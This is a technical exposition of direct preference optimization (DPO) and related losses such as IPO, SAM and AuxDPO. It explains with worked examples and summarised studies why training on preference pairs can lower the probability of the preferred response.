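A training step moves against this gradient, following the SFT direction for the preferred response and the opposite direction for the rejected one. The weight σ(−m) is the probability of the wrong label under the implicit rewards. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.5 at zero and 0.12 at 2, so pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

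SFT updates shrink as the model learns to produce the demonstrated tokens, whereas DPO updates become small once the margin between the preferred and rejected responses is large, even if the preferred response is still improbable.

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, even if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. Suppose it makes the rejected response 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one, a difference of 10 in log-probability. If training with β = 0.1 closes half of that difference, the margin is 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.474. The implicit rewards now rank the pair correctly, but the model is still about 150 times as likely to produce the rejected response.

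Swamy and colleagues prove that in one special case, lowering the rejected response's probability has no effect on average. They consider a variant of SPIN, a method in which the preferred response is a demonstration and the rejected response is a fresh sample from the model. Their variant uses a loss that is linear in the margin, so every pair has the same weight. The average of ∇ log π over the model's own samples is

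sum over y of π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = sum over y of ∇π(y | x) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. The expected update is then exactly that of SFT on the demonstrations. A preference loss can therefore differ from SFT on the preferred responses because its weight varies from pair to pair, or because its rejected responses are not fresh samples from the current model.

### Only the gap counts

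The DPO loss depends on the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's log-ratio. The table shows several ways to reach the same loss with β = 0.1.

| Preferred log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Gap | Margin | Loss | Probability of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | unchanged |
| 5 | −15 | 20 | 2 | 0.127 | about 150 times higher |
| 0 | −20 | 20 | 2 | 0.127 | unchanged |
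| −5 | −25 | 20 | 2 | 0.127 | about 150 times lower |

In the last row, the rejected response has become about 72 billion times less likely, which more than offsets the fall in the preferred response's probability. These factors are so large because small changes at each token multiply over the whole response. Over 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −5 amounts to a fall of about 2.5% in the average token's probability, and a log-ratio of −25 to a fall of about 12%.

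When both responses lose probability, it goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss has no term for them. If the data compared every possible answer, the gaps would determine the whole distribution, since the probabilities must also sum to one. But a dataset usually has only a few answers to each prompt, so many models can have the same gaps and the same loss. The KL penalty in J covers every answer the model might give, whereas the DPO loss measures departures from the reference only on responses in the dataset.

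A label does not determine which row of the table is best for a given pair, because it is the same whether both responses are good or both are bad. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would make sense to imitate both responses if they are good, but that the model should forget both if they are bad.

### Near-certain preferences and the squared loss

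Azar and colleagues object that DPO's margin can grow without limit. If everyone prefers y_w to y_l, the Bradley-Terry model can match that probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in scores. The optimal model then gives y_l a probability of zero, however strong a KL penalty β sets.

Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but most datasets make them look unanimous. If 80% of people prefer an answer and a dataset records only one person's judgment, the observed preference is 100% for one answer or the other. Even with five judgments, there is a 33% chance that all five favour the more popular answer. For a single label, the loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.0067 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling as the margin grows. With a larger β, a smaller gap produces the same margin, so β affects how far the model moves in a limited number of steps, but it doesn't set a margin at which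 the loss stops falling.

Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage training may suffer less from this problem because reward models tend to underfit. Regularization keeps the reward scores finite even when the labels are unanimous, so the KL penalty can still balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection, though Azar and colleagues acknowledge that developers can still stop training early.

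Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), starts from a more general objective, which is to maximize the average of an increasing function Ψ of the probability that the model's answer beats a comparison answer, again minus a KL penalty. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and Ψ is the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], this objective has the same optimum as two-stage training and DPO. The log-odds has no upper limit. Improving a win probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to it, while improving one from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. IPO uses the probability itself, so the reward for an answer is its chance of beating a random comparison answer. This reward cannot exceed 1, so β always has an effect.

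The resulting loss for one pair is

L_IPO = ( log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] − 1/(2β) )²

The target of 1/(2β) comes from counting every pair twice, once in each order. The squared error has a target gap of 1/β when the preferred response comes first and a target of zero when the rejected response comes first. The sum of the two errors is lowest when the gap is halfway between these targets.

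With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5, which makes the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's about 150 times what it was under the reference model. The gap of 20 in the table overshoots this target. Moving from a gap of 0 to 20 raises the IPO loss from 25 to 225, although it lowers the DPO loss. Conflicting labels reduce the gap that minimises the IPO loss. If 80% of the labels for a pair favour one response and 20% the other, that gap is 3.

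Azar and colleagues work out a case with two answers, a reference model that gives each a probability of 0.5, and raters who always prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 1 for every β. IPO's optimum gives it 0.51 when β is 10, 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.993 when β is 0.1. They also trained small models with three possible answers, comparing each pair once, with one answer winning both of its comparisons. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on that answer at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when β was large. These experiments isolate the mechanism, but they involve no language model or long answers, and they run until training converges.

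*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the gap between the two responses' log-ratios but does not fix either response's probability. If the target gap is 5, log-ratios of −5 and −10 give an IPO loss of zero, although the preferred response has become about 150 times less likely. Azar and colleagues prove in an appendix that IPO's optimum is not unique when the data omit some answers. Suppose the pairs compare only the first two of three answers, the reference model is uniform, raters always prefer the first answer, and β = 1. The first answer should then be 1.65 times as probable as the second. Probabilities of 0.415, 0.252 and 0.333 meet this condition, but so do 0.0165, 0.0100 and 0.9735, which give almost all the probability to an answer that no one compared with the others.

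Another criticism is that IPO uses the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that this strengthens the training signal for pairs of nearly equal quality and weakens it for pairs that are far apart. Viano and colleagues instead add a rating gap, an estimate of how much better the preferred response is. Their variant of DPO subtracts a scaled version of the rating gap from the margin, so a pair with a larger rating gap needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. Ratings help most where labels alone carry little information. For example, the lower-scored response wins 0.7% of comparisons when the score difference is 5 and 0.09% when it is 7, so a hundred labels would hardly distinguish the two cases.

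### When direct and two-stage training agree

The derivation implies that minimizing the DPO loss leads to the same model as fitting a reward model and then maximizing J. Azar and colleagues prove that this holds even for preferences that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent, as long as the reward-model loss has a minimizer with finite scores. For such preferences, the model that both methods produce is based on an imperfect summary of them.

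Swamy and colleagues' conditions are that the reward model and the language model can express the same set of reward functions, and that both stages reach their exact optimum. If the objective includes a reference model, the language model must also be able to represent the optimal distribution. Under these conditions, the reward model and DPO maximize the same likelihood with differently labelled parameters, and the labelling does not change which solution is best. The researchers add that a reward model cannot contain more information about human preferences than the pairs it was trained on, and that sampling from the language model creates no new human judgments.

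In practice, the two methods give different results. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with two-stage training that used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. The methods differed in their optimization algorithm as well as the number of stages, so the gap may have little to do with reward models.

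Swamy and colleagues removed that difference by using the DPO loss in both arms. They fine-tuned open Pythia language models on the same summarization task. In the offline arm, DPO used the original human preference pairs. In the online arm, they first trained a reward model on those pairs, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the language model, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. Everything else stayed the same, including the number of training steps. GPT-4o preferred the online models' summaries more often, across three random seeds. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels, and improved it more than a second pass over the offline data did.

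The researchers then tested several explanations:

- Extra samples might make the optimization easier. But adding prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data, barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might benefit more than language models from varied data. But online training still improved the DPO model when all the pairs came from the SFT model alone.
- Reward models might generalize better. They did predict held-out labels more accurately than scores built from token probabilities, and adding a reference model to those scores reduced accuracy further. But this leaves open why networks with the same starting point and data should differ.

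Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can then learn to judge summaries well from fewer pairs than it would need to learn to write them well directly, and reinforcement learning limits the search to language models that score well under that simple reward model. They found that a reward model much smaller than the language model selected the best of many summaries almost as well as one of equal size. The explanation fits their results, but the results come from one task, and the researchers say they cannot conclusively rule out that the other factors contributed. The explanation also gives no reason to expect two-stage training to do better on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

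Disagreement also arises when the language model cannot represent π*. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest reward function that the network can express. Which function is closest depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data, so changing which answers raters compare can change the result, even if nobody's preferences change.

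They show this with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer has a probability of one third. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Nearly all the comparisons in the example are between the first and third answers. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ. With β = 10, θ ends up close to 0.1. The best answer's probability falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97.

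Two-stage training avoids this outcome if the data includes enough of the rarer comparisons for the reward model to learn all three rewards. Maximizing J with the same one-parameter model gives θ of about −0.05, which raises the best answer's probability to 0.350 and the average reward to 2.02. DPO also moves θ in the right direction, to about −0.043, if each comparison occurs equally often. The failure therefore requires both a restricted model and unbalanced data. It can occur without noisy labels or a shortage of data, since the example assumes unlimited preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

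It is uncertain how far this applies to large language models. Their billions of weights make them far more flexible than a model with one parameter, but they still cannot set the probability of every response independently. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes a related failure in which a restricted model extrapolates wrongly to responses outside the dataset and lowers the probabilities of preferred responses inside it. Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified loss, AuxDPO, with auxiliary variables that account for some of the reward differences the network cannot express. They report that it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO in their language model experiments.

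## What a preference gradient does to a softmax

A DPO step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, yet both can fall. We can work out when this can happen from the math of a single update. The simplest case is a single token position.

### Four tokens at one position

Suppose four tokens can come next, with the probabilities in the table, and training can move each logit freely. The last two columns give the rate at which each token's log-probability changes at the start of a training step.

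| Token | Probability | Downward push only | Both pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.80 | +0.15 | −0.09 |
| Preferred | 0.10 | −0.55 | +0.91 |
| Other | 0.09 | −0.56 | −0.09 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −1.64 | −1.09 |

The downward push changes the rejected token's logit at a rate of −0.99 and every other logit at a rate equal to that token's own probability. The preferred token's logit therefore rises, but the most likely token's logit rises eight times as fast. Log-probabilities depend on how each logit moves relative to the average, weighted by probability:

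0.80 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.09 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.648

Subtracting 0.648 from each logit's rate gives the third column. The preferred token's logit rises at a rate of only 0.10, so its log-probability falls at a rate of 0.55.

After a step of size 1, the four probabilities are 0.893, 0.055, 0.049 and 0.002. The most likely token has gained 0.093. Only 0.008 of this gain came from the rejected token, which had little probability to lose. The rest came from the preferred token and the fourth token.

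The same algebra gives a general rule for small steps. When training pushes down a rejected token, another token i gains probability only if

p_i > (sum of all the squared probabilities) − p_rejected

The right-hand side is 0.648 here, and only the most likely token exceeds it.

The upward push on the preferred token changes its logit at a rate of 0.90 and the others at −0.80, −0.09 and −0.01. When this is added to the downward push on the rejected token, the terms that depend on the tokens' probabilities cancel. The preferred token's logit then rises at a rate of 1, the rejected token's logit falls at the same rate, and the other two don't change. The average of these rates, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, is 0.09, so the preferred token's log-probability rises at a rate of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. In general this rate is 1 − p_preferred + p_rejected, which is never negative.

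The same reasoning applies to whole responses if every prefix has its own free logits. The two pushes cancel on any opening tokens the responses share. Where the responses first differ, the preferred token gains probability, as in the table. After that point the prefixes differ, so the preferred response's tokens receive only upward pushes. Training on a single pair could therefore never lower the preferred response's probability.

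A fall therefore depends on parameters that several predictions share. Razin and colleagues analyse sharing within a position, where raising one token's logit can also raise a similar token's. Sharing also occurs between prefixes because the network uses the same weights everywhere. Lowering a token's logit after the rejected response's prefix can therefore affect predictions after the preferred response's prefix, where no matching increase cancels the effect.

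### How training on one example changes another prediction

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this influence into three factors. Let u be the context on which the model trains, o the context in which a researcher observes its predictions, and η the learning rate. After one small step,

change in log π at o ≈ −η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits in the training context. For SFT, it is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot target. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight change that moves the logits at u also moves the logits at o. A converts logit changes into log-probability changes by subtracting their weighted average, like the 0.648 subtracted above. For a multi-token response, the right-hand side becomes a sum over the training tokens.

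DPO has two such products, one for each response:

change in log π at o ≈ −η × A(o) × [ K(o, u_w) × G_w − K(o, u_l) × G_l ]

Both G_w and G_l include the DPO weight, β × σ(−m), where m is the margin. If the contexts u_w and u_l are identical, the two K factors are also identical, and the terms cancel as they did in the table. As the contexts become less alike, less of the downward push cancels.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate K with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the network treats the two shapes as similar. Training a language model on one answer can raise the probability of a paraphrase in the same way.

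The formula is a first-order approximation whose error grows with the square of the learning rate, and it assumes teacher forcing. To explain a whole training run, the researchers also assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They checked this directly in the digit classifier by computing K throughout training. Doing the same for a language model would have taken too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on K's size instead, which is weaker evidence.

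### The squeezing effect

To isolate the downward push, Ren and Sutherland analyse a classifier with a softmax output and fixed features, in which training changes only the final layer. They prove that pushing down one class lowers its probability and raises that of the most probable remaining class. They also describe three tendencies, which they do not prove for every distribution:

- Classes that already have a high probability tend to gain more, and those with a low probability tend to lose.
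- The more concentrated the distribution, the more of the probability moves to the top class.
- The less likely the rejected class, the more the other classes lose to the top one.

When steps are small, the rule from the four-token example explains all of these. If all tokens are equally likely, the sum of squared probabilities equals the rejected token's probability, so the threshold is zero and every other token gains equally. The threshold rises if the distribution becomes more concentrated, because the sum of squares grows, or if the rejected token's probability falls, because less is subtracted from that sum.

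Pushing down a likely token has a very different effect. If the rejected token in the example were the one with probability 0.80, the threshold would be −0.142, and the log-probabilities of the other three would rise at rates of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.15. The rejected token's logit would fall at a rate of 0.20, compared with 0.99 for the token with probability 0.01. At a given margin, DPO therefore pushes hardest on rejected tokens that the model was already very unlikely to produce.

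This gives developers a reason to care where rejected responses come from. On-policy responses are usually fairly probable under the trained model, whereas off-policy ones may contain tokens to which it assigns very low probability. Ren and Sutherland simulated both cases with 50 classes. Pushing down the most probable class moved its probability mainly to three other likely classes. Pushing down a class with a probability of about 0.00001 increased the probability of the top class and reduced the probabilities of those same three.

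The proof does not cover the upward push or features that change during training. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the upward push cancels the squeezing effect when the contexts are identical, but argue that squeezing still dominates when they are dissimilar. They leave the analysis of how the two pushes interact to future work.

### Where the probability went in language models

Ren and Sutherland then trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. They used 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response, including ChatGPT's paraphrases of the preferred and rejected answers, answers to other questions, and the preferred answer with its words shuffled.

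During SFT, the preferred answers became steadily more likely. Their paraphrases became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while the shuffled answers became less likely from the start. Preferred answers to other training questions also became more likely, even though the model never saw them paired with the question being asked. The researchers suggest this may be one source of hallucination, since a model can answer one question with material it learned for another.

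During DPO, almost every response the researchers tracked eventually lost probability, including the preferred one. Paraphrases of the preferred answer fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected answer, as the K factors would predict. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in each preferred response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). The preferred response's own log-probability had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90.

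This is good evidence that the model's distribution became more concentrated, as squeezing implies. At any position where the preferred response's token was already the most likely, squeezing should have raised its probability, so the response presumably lost probability at positions where another token was the most likely. Ren and Sutherland also suggest that this concentration explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

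The likelihood of the tracked responses also fell faster during DPO after ten epochs of SFT on the preferred answers than after one. Longer SFT both concentrates the distribution and makes the rejected answers less likely, so this result fits the theory but doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Training on the rejected answers first

One proposed remedy is to train on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones during SFT, and then run DPO as usual. This raises the probability of the rejected answers before DPO lowers it.

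Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Qwen1.5-1.8B with two epochs of SFT. They generated answers to 1,000 test questions and used two language models to compare them with answers from the standard procedure. The table gives the win rate of the model that also trained on rejected answers.

| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
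| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extra SFT data made the model slightly worse, which is unsurprising because half of the demonstrations were answers that raters had rejected. After DPO, the model trained on the extra data did better with both judges, though its advantage was much smaller with Claude as the judge. As intended, the log-probabilities of other responses fell more slowly, and those of the most likely tokens rose less.

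The comparison doesn't isolate squeezing, because the modified procedure also doubles the number of SFT examples. A control with the same number of additional good answers would show how much of the gain comes from the rejected answers. Ren and Sutherland note that many rejected answers in these datasets are reasonable replies. The method would be harder to justify if the rejected answers were dangerous or false.

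### When the two gradients overlap

A more general condition for a fall does not require fixed features. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to all the model's weights. A small DPO step then gives

change in log π(y_w | x) ≈ C × ( ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l )

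change in log π(y_l | x) ≈ C × ( g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖² )

C is positive and equals the learning rate times the DPO weight. The inner product g_w · g_l is large when parameter changes that make one response more likely also make the other more likely. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting dependence gradient entanglement. The preferred response loses probability when the inner product exceeds ‖g_w‖².

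In the four-token example, with the logits as the parameters, ‖g_w‖² is 1.458, ‖g_l‖² is 1.638 and the inner product is 0.548. The preferred token's log-probability therefore rises at a rate of 1.458 − 0.548 = 0.91, as before. Suppose that in a real network ‖g_w‖² is 1, ‖g_l‖² is 4 and the inner product is 1.5. The preferred response's log-probability then changes by −0.5C and the rejected response's by −2.5C, so both fall while the gap between them grows by 2C.

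To first order, the gap can never shrink, because its change is C × ‖g_w − g_l‖². So either the preferred response's probability rises while the rejected one's falls, or both fall, or both rise. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that both probabilities tended to rise in Mistral 7B and fall in Llama-3 8B. They report that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes it more likely that both fall than that both rise.

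Their analysis extends to other preference losses, which can weight the two gradients differently. If a loss weights g_w by d_w and g_l by d_l, the preferred response becomes more likely when the inner product is below (d_w/d_l) × ‖g_w‖². Doubling the preferred response's weight in the numerical example would change its log-probability by +0.5 instead of −0.5. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred response has the same effect because it raises d_w. SimPO divides each log-probability by the response's length, so d_w/d_l is the rejected length divided by the preferred length, and the condition is harder to meet when the preferred response is longer.

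These equations assume a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. They leave out the effect of other pairs in the same batch and of optimizers that rescale the gradient. Because they hold for any differentiable model, they also give little indication of how large the inner product will be in a particular model. Yuan and colleagues find that it tends to grow as the two responses share more tokens.

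### Winning rates and the influence of other pairs

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different condition, which depends on a response's comparisons across the whole dataset. They prove that a DPO step raises the response's probability if its true winning rate is higher than its implied winning rate, and lowers it if the true rate is lower. The true winning rate is the probability that the response is preferred to those it is compared with in the data, and the implied winning rate is the same probability computed from the model's implicit rewards.

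At the start of training all the margins are zero, so every implied winning rate is 50%. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons gains probability until its implied rate reaches 70%. One that wins 40% loses probability, even if it is a good answer that is mostly compared with better ones. A drop in the probability of a response marked as preferred could therefore reflect the data correctly, if that response loses most of its other comparisons.

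This cannot explain why preferred responses lose probability in a typical dataset, where each appears in only one pair. Such a response has an observed winning rate of 100%, and its implied rate is always lower, so the theorem predicts that it will gain probability at every step. Kim and colleagues tested this by taking one gradient step on a single pair. As predicted, the preferred response gained probability and the rejected one lost it, though a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also gained. When they took one step on a whole batch, many preferred responses lost probability.

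The batch result shows where the theorem's central simplification fails. The underlying equation makes a response's change depend only on its own comparisons and its own gradient, as if each response had separate parameters, which is not the case in a language model. Kim and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to correlations in meaning between responses. The equation also sets the change for responses outside the data to zero, which is generally incorrect for a softmax. In the four-token example, the two tokens outside the pair each lose log-probability at a rate of 0.09.

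### Derivatives in probabilities and in log-probabilities

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2025) traces the problem to an imbalance between DPO's two gradients. The derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability is π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x) times as large as the derivative with respect to the preferred response's. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its derivative grows without limit while the preferred response's derivative vanishes, provided β is below 1. The paper describes three consequences: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and probability spreads to responses outside the data.

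The imbalance depends largely on the choice of variable. Training changes probabilities only indirectly, through the model's weights and then the logits. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.01, the derivatives with respect to their probabilities differ by a factor of ten. The derivatives with respect to their log-probabilities are equal in size whatever the probabilities are, and that size is the DPO weight. Yan and colleagues contrast DPO with reward models, whose two scores always receive gradients of equal size, but DPO's two log-probabilities do too.

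Yan and colleagues reproduced the three consequences in a simulation. They trained a small network on four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the preference pairs. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it as the unseen responses gained. The effect was mildest when both the preferred and rejected responses started out fairly likely. They note that the network was trained on the same few examples far more often than a language model would be in ordinary DPO, which exaggerates the effect.

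They also varied the sources of the preferred and rejected responses when training two Baichuan2 models on mathematics. The off-policy preferred responses were the dataset's solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
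|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The 13B results closely match the squeezing account, since both settings with off-policy rejected responses scored below the untrained model and both with on-policy rejected responses scored above it. The 33B model does not follow this pattern, because its second-best score came from training on entirely off-policy pairs. The response sources also differ in quality and style, so probability under the trained model is only one possible reason for the score differences.

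Yan and colleagues propose slowing the fall in the rejected response's probability by giving it a smaller β than the preferred response. In a poem-writing task with the preferred response's β at 0.1, lowering the rejected response's β improved performance at first, but the improvement was no longer consistent below about 0.08.

### Directions of high curvature

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these analyses, extends Ren and Sutherland's classifier. It follows the gradient of the log-likelihood loss on the logits, which it calls the residual, and splits it into directions according to the loss's curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the logits move along each direction. With free logits and a small step of size η, pushing the target up multiplies the residual's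 component along a direction of curvature λ by about 1 − ηλ, and pushing it down multiplies that component by about 1 + ηλ. When the target is pushed down, the residual therefore grows fastest along the directions of highest curvature.

The four-token example has three such directions, with curvatures of 0.234, 0.095 and 0.013. Moving in the highest-curvature direction raises the most likely token and lowers the preferred and other tokens. Moving in the lowest-curvature direction mainly lowers the rejected token relative to the rest. Pushing the rejected token down therefore makes the shift towards the most likely token grow at 18 times the proportional rate of the intended change.

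Luo and colleagues counter this with an existing training method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Each step moves the weights a short distance, ρ, in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In their analysis, this adds a correction proportional to the square of the curvature, so the correction is strongest in the directions where squeezing is fastest. The sign of ρ matters when they analyse the two pushes separately, but in the usual form of the DPO loss, a positive ρ dampens the harmful growth from the downward push and strengthens the upward push.

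The theory again assumes fixed features and small steps, and it treats the upward and downward pushes separately. The claim that SAM slows the rejected token's fall needs further technical conditions. Luo and colleagues use "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably, although the preferred response can lose probability for reasons other than squeezing, such as similarity between token embeddings.

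Full SAM nearly doubles the computation per step, so a variant called logits-SAM perturbs only the output layer, which holds 4.6% of the trainable parameters in Pythia-2.8B. This added 2–3% to the training time. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B that tracked the probabilities directly, SAM raised the probabilities of the preferred responses, slowed the fall of the rejected ones and stopped the model's most confident responses from gaining probability. These measurements support the proposed mechanism more directly than the benchmark scores do.

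The benchmark gains were mostly modest. On Reddit summaries, Pythia-2.8B's win rate against the SFT model rose from 84.2% with ordinary DPO to 89.6% with logits-SAM, and its win rate against the human-preferred summaries rose from 34.8% to 36.6%. The logits-SAM figures use ρ = 0.0001, the best of the values tried, while DPO kept its recommended settings. With ρ = 0.001, the win rate against the human-preferred summaries was 29.9%, lower than with ordinary DPO.

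## Training runs in which the preferred response lost probability

Training a network on a single preference pair can make the preferred response less likely, even when both responses are one token long. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" on one prompt, and the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This could not happen if training could move every logit freely.

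### One prompt and two one-token answers

The prompts came from Persona, a dataset in which each prompt contains a statement and the model says whether it agrees. Razin and colleagues ran one epoch of SFT on 1,000 of these prompts with one-word answers. They then chose one prompt at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on it, with β = 0.1. They did this ten times for each pair of answers. They discarded any run in which the loss ever rose, so unstable training is unlikely to explain the results.

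| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none listed |
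| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

These figures are averages over runs, and they give the largest fall between any two steps, not the change from the first step to the last. In the Llama-3-8B runs with "Yes" and "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.53 in the first five steps, but "Yes" later lost almost all its probability to other spellings of the word. By step 100, "yes" with a leading space had gained 0.69 and "yes" without one had gained 0.26. These spellings are separate tokens in the softmax, although a reader would see them as the same answer.

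Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. By that standard, the largest fall in the table was benign. The harmful cases occurred where the preferred and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps, and "Yes" was among the top three gainers in all eight runs the researchers kept.

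The harmful shifts did not last. By step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90 in probability in those OLMo-1B runs. In the Llama-3-8B runs that preferred "Sure" to "Yes", words such as "No" and "Maybe" were each among the top gainers in only one of five runs at step 5, and by step 100 "Sure" had gained 0.86. But ordinary DPO training may end with the probability still on the wrong words, because it visits each pair only once or a few times.

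Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, on training with many examples or long answers, or on the SFT stage. These runs show that none of these factors is necessary for displacement, although some may make it worse. Without SFT, the probability of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to almost zero. Preferred responses also lost probability under IPO, though often less.

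### How the opposite answer can gain

A token's logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding and the token's output vector, which is its row in the matrix that converts embeddings into logits. The logits of tokens with similar output vectors therefore tend to rise and fall together. The table shows an example with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors, in which training changes only the hidden embedding.

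| Token | Output vector | Probability | Rate of change of logit | Rate of change of log-probability | Probability after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | (1, 1) | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.41 |
| Rejected | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.03 |
| Third | (−1, 2) | 0.3 | 2 | +0.8 | 0.56 |

DPO increases the difference between the first two log-probabilities. The softmax total cancels in that difference, leaving the inner product of the hidden embedding with (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). Training therefore moves the embedding in the direction (0, 1), and each logit changes at a rate equal to the second coordinate of its output vector. The probability-weighted average of these rates is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.2. Subtracting 1.2 from each logit's rate gives the rate at which its log-probability changes.

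The preferred token loses probability even though the gap between it and the rejected token grows at a rate of 1. If training continues in this direction, the third token's probability approaches 1 while the DPO loss approaches zero.

The subtraction removes whatever the two answers have in common. Suppose the first coordinate roughly represents negation. "No" and "Never" share it, so it cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. A token with a negative first coordinate, such as "Yes", can then gain probability if its second coordinate is large. The example is simplified, but Razin and colleagues found a similar geometry in their models. For every pair of answers in the first table, the difference between the two output vectors had a larger component perpendicular to the preferred token's vector than along it.

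If training also moves the output vectors, the preferred token receives an extra upward push, equal to (1 − p_preferred + p_rejected) times the squared length of the hidden embedding. The embedding that produces the probabilities in the example is (1.24, 1.79), with a squared length of 4.75, so the extra push is about 2.4 and the preferred token would gain probability. The preferred token loses probability only if the hidden embedding moves far enough, relative to the output vectors, to outweigh this push. That is plausible in a deep network, because most of the weights help to compute the embedding.

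Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token never loses probability when the hidden embedding is fixed and only the output vectors are trained. They therefore argue that the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland derived with fixed features, cannot fully explain likelihood displacement.

### A similarity score for preference pairs

Longer answers have a hidden embedding at every position. Razin and colleagues derive the rate at which the preferred response's log-probability changes, treating each embedding as if training could move it independently. The result includes inner products between the embeddings of the two responses, each with a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. They found that over 69% of the coefficients were positive on average, and set them all to 1. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

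CHES = s_w · s_l − ‖s_w‖²

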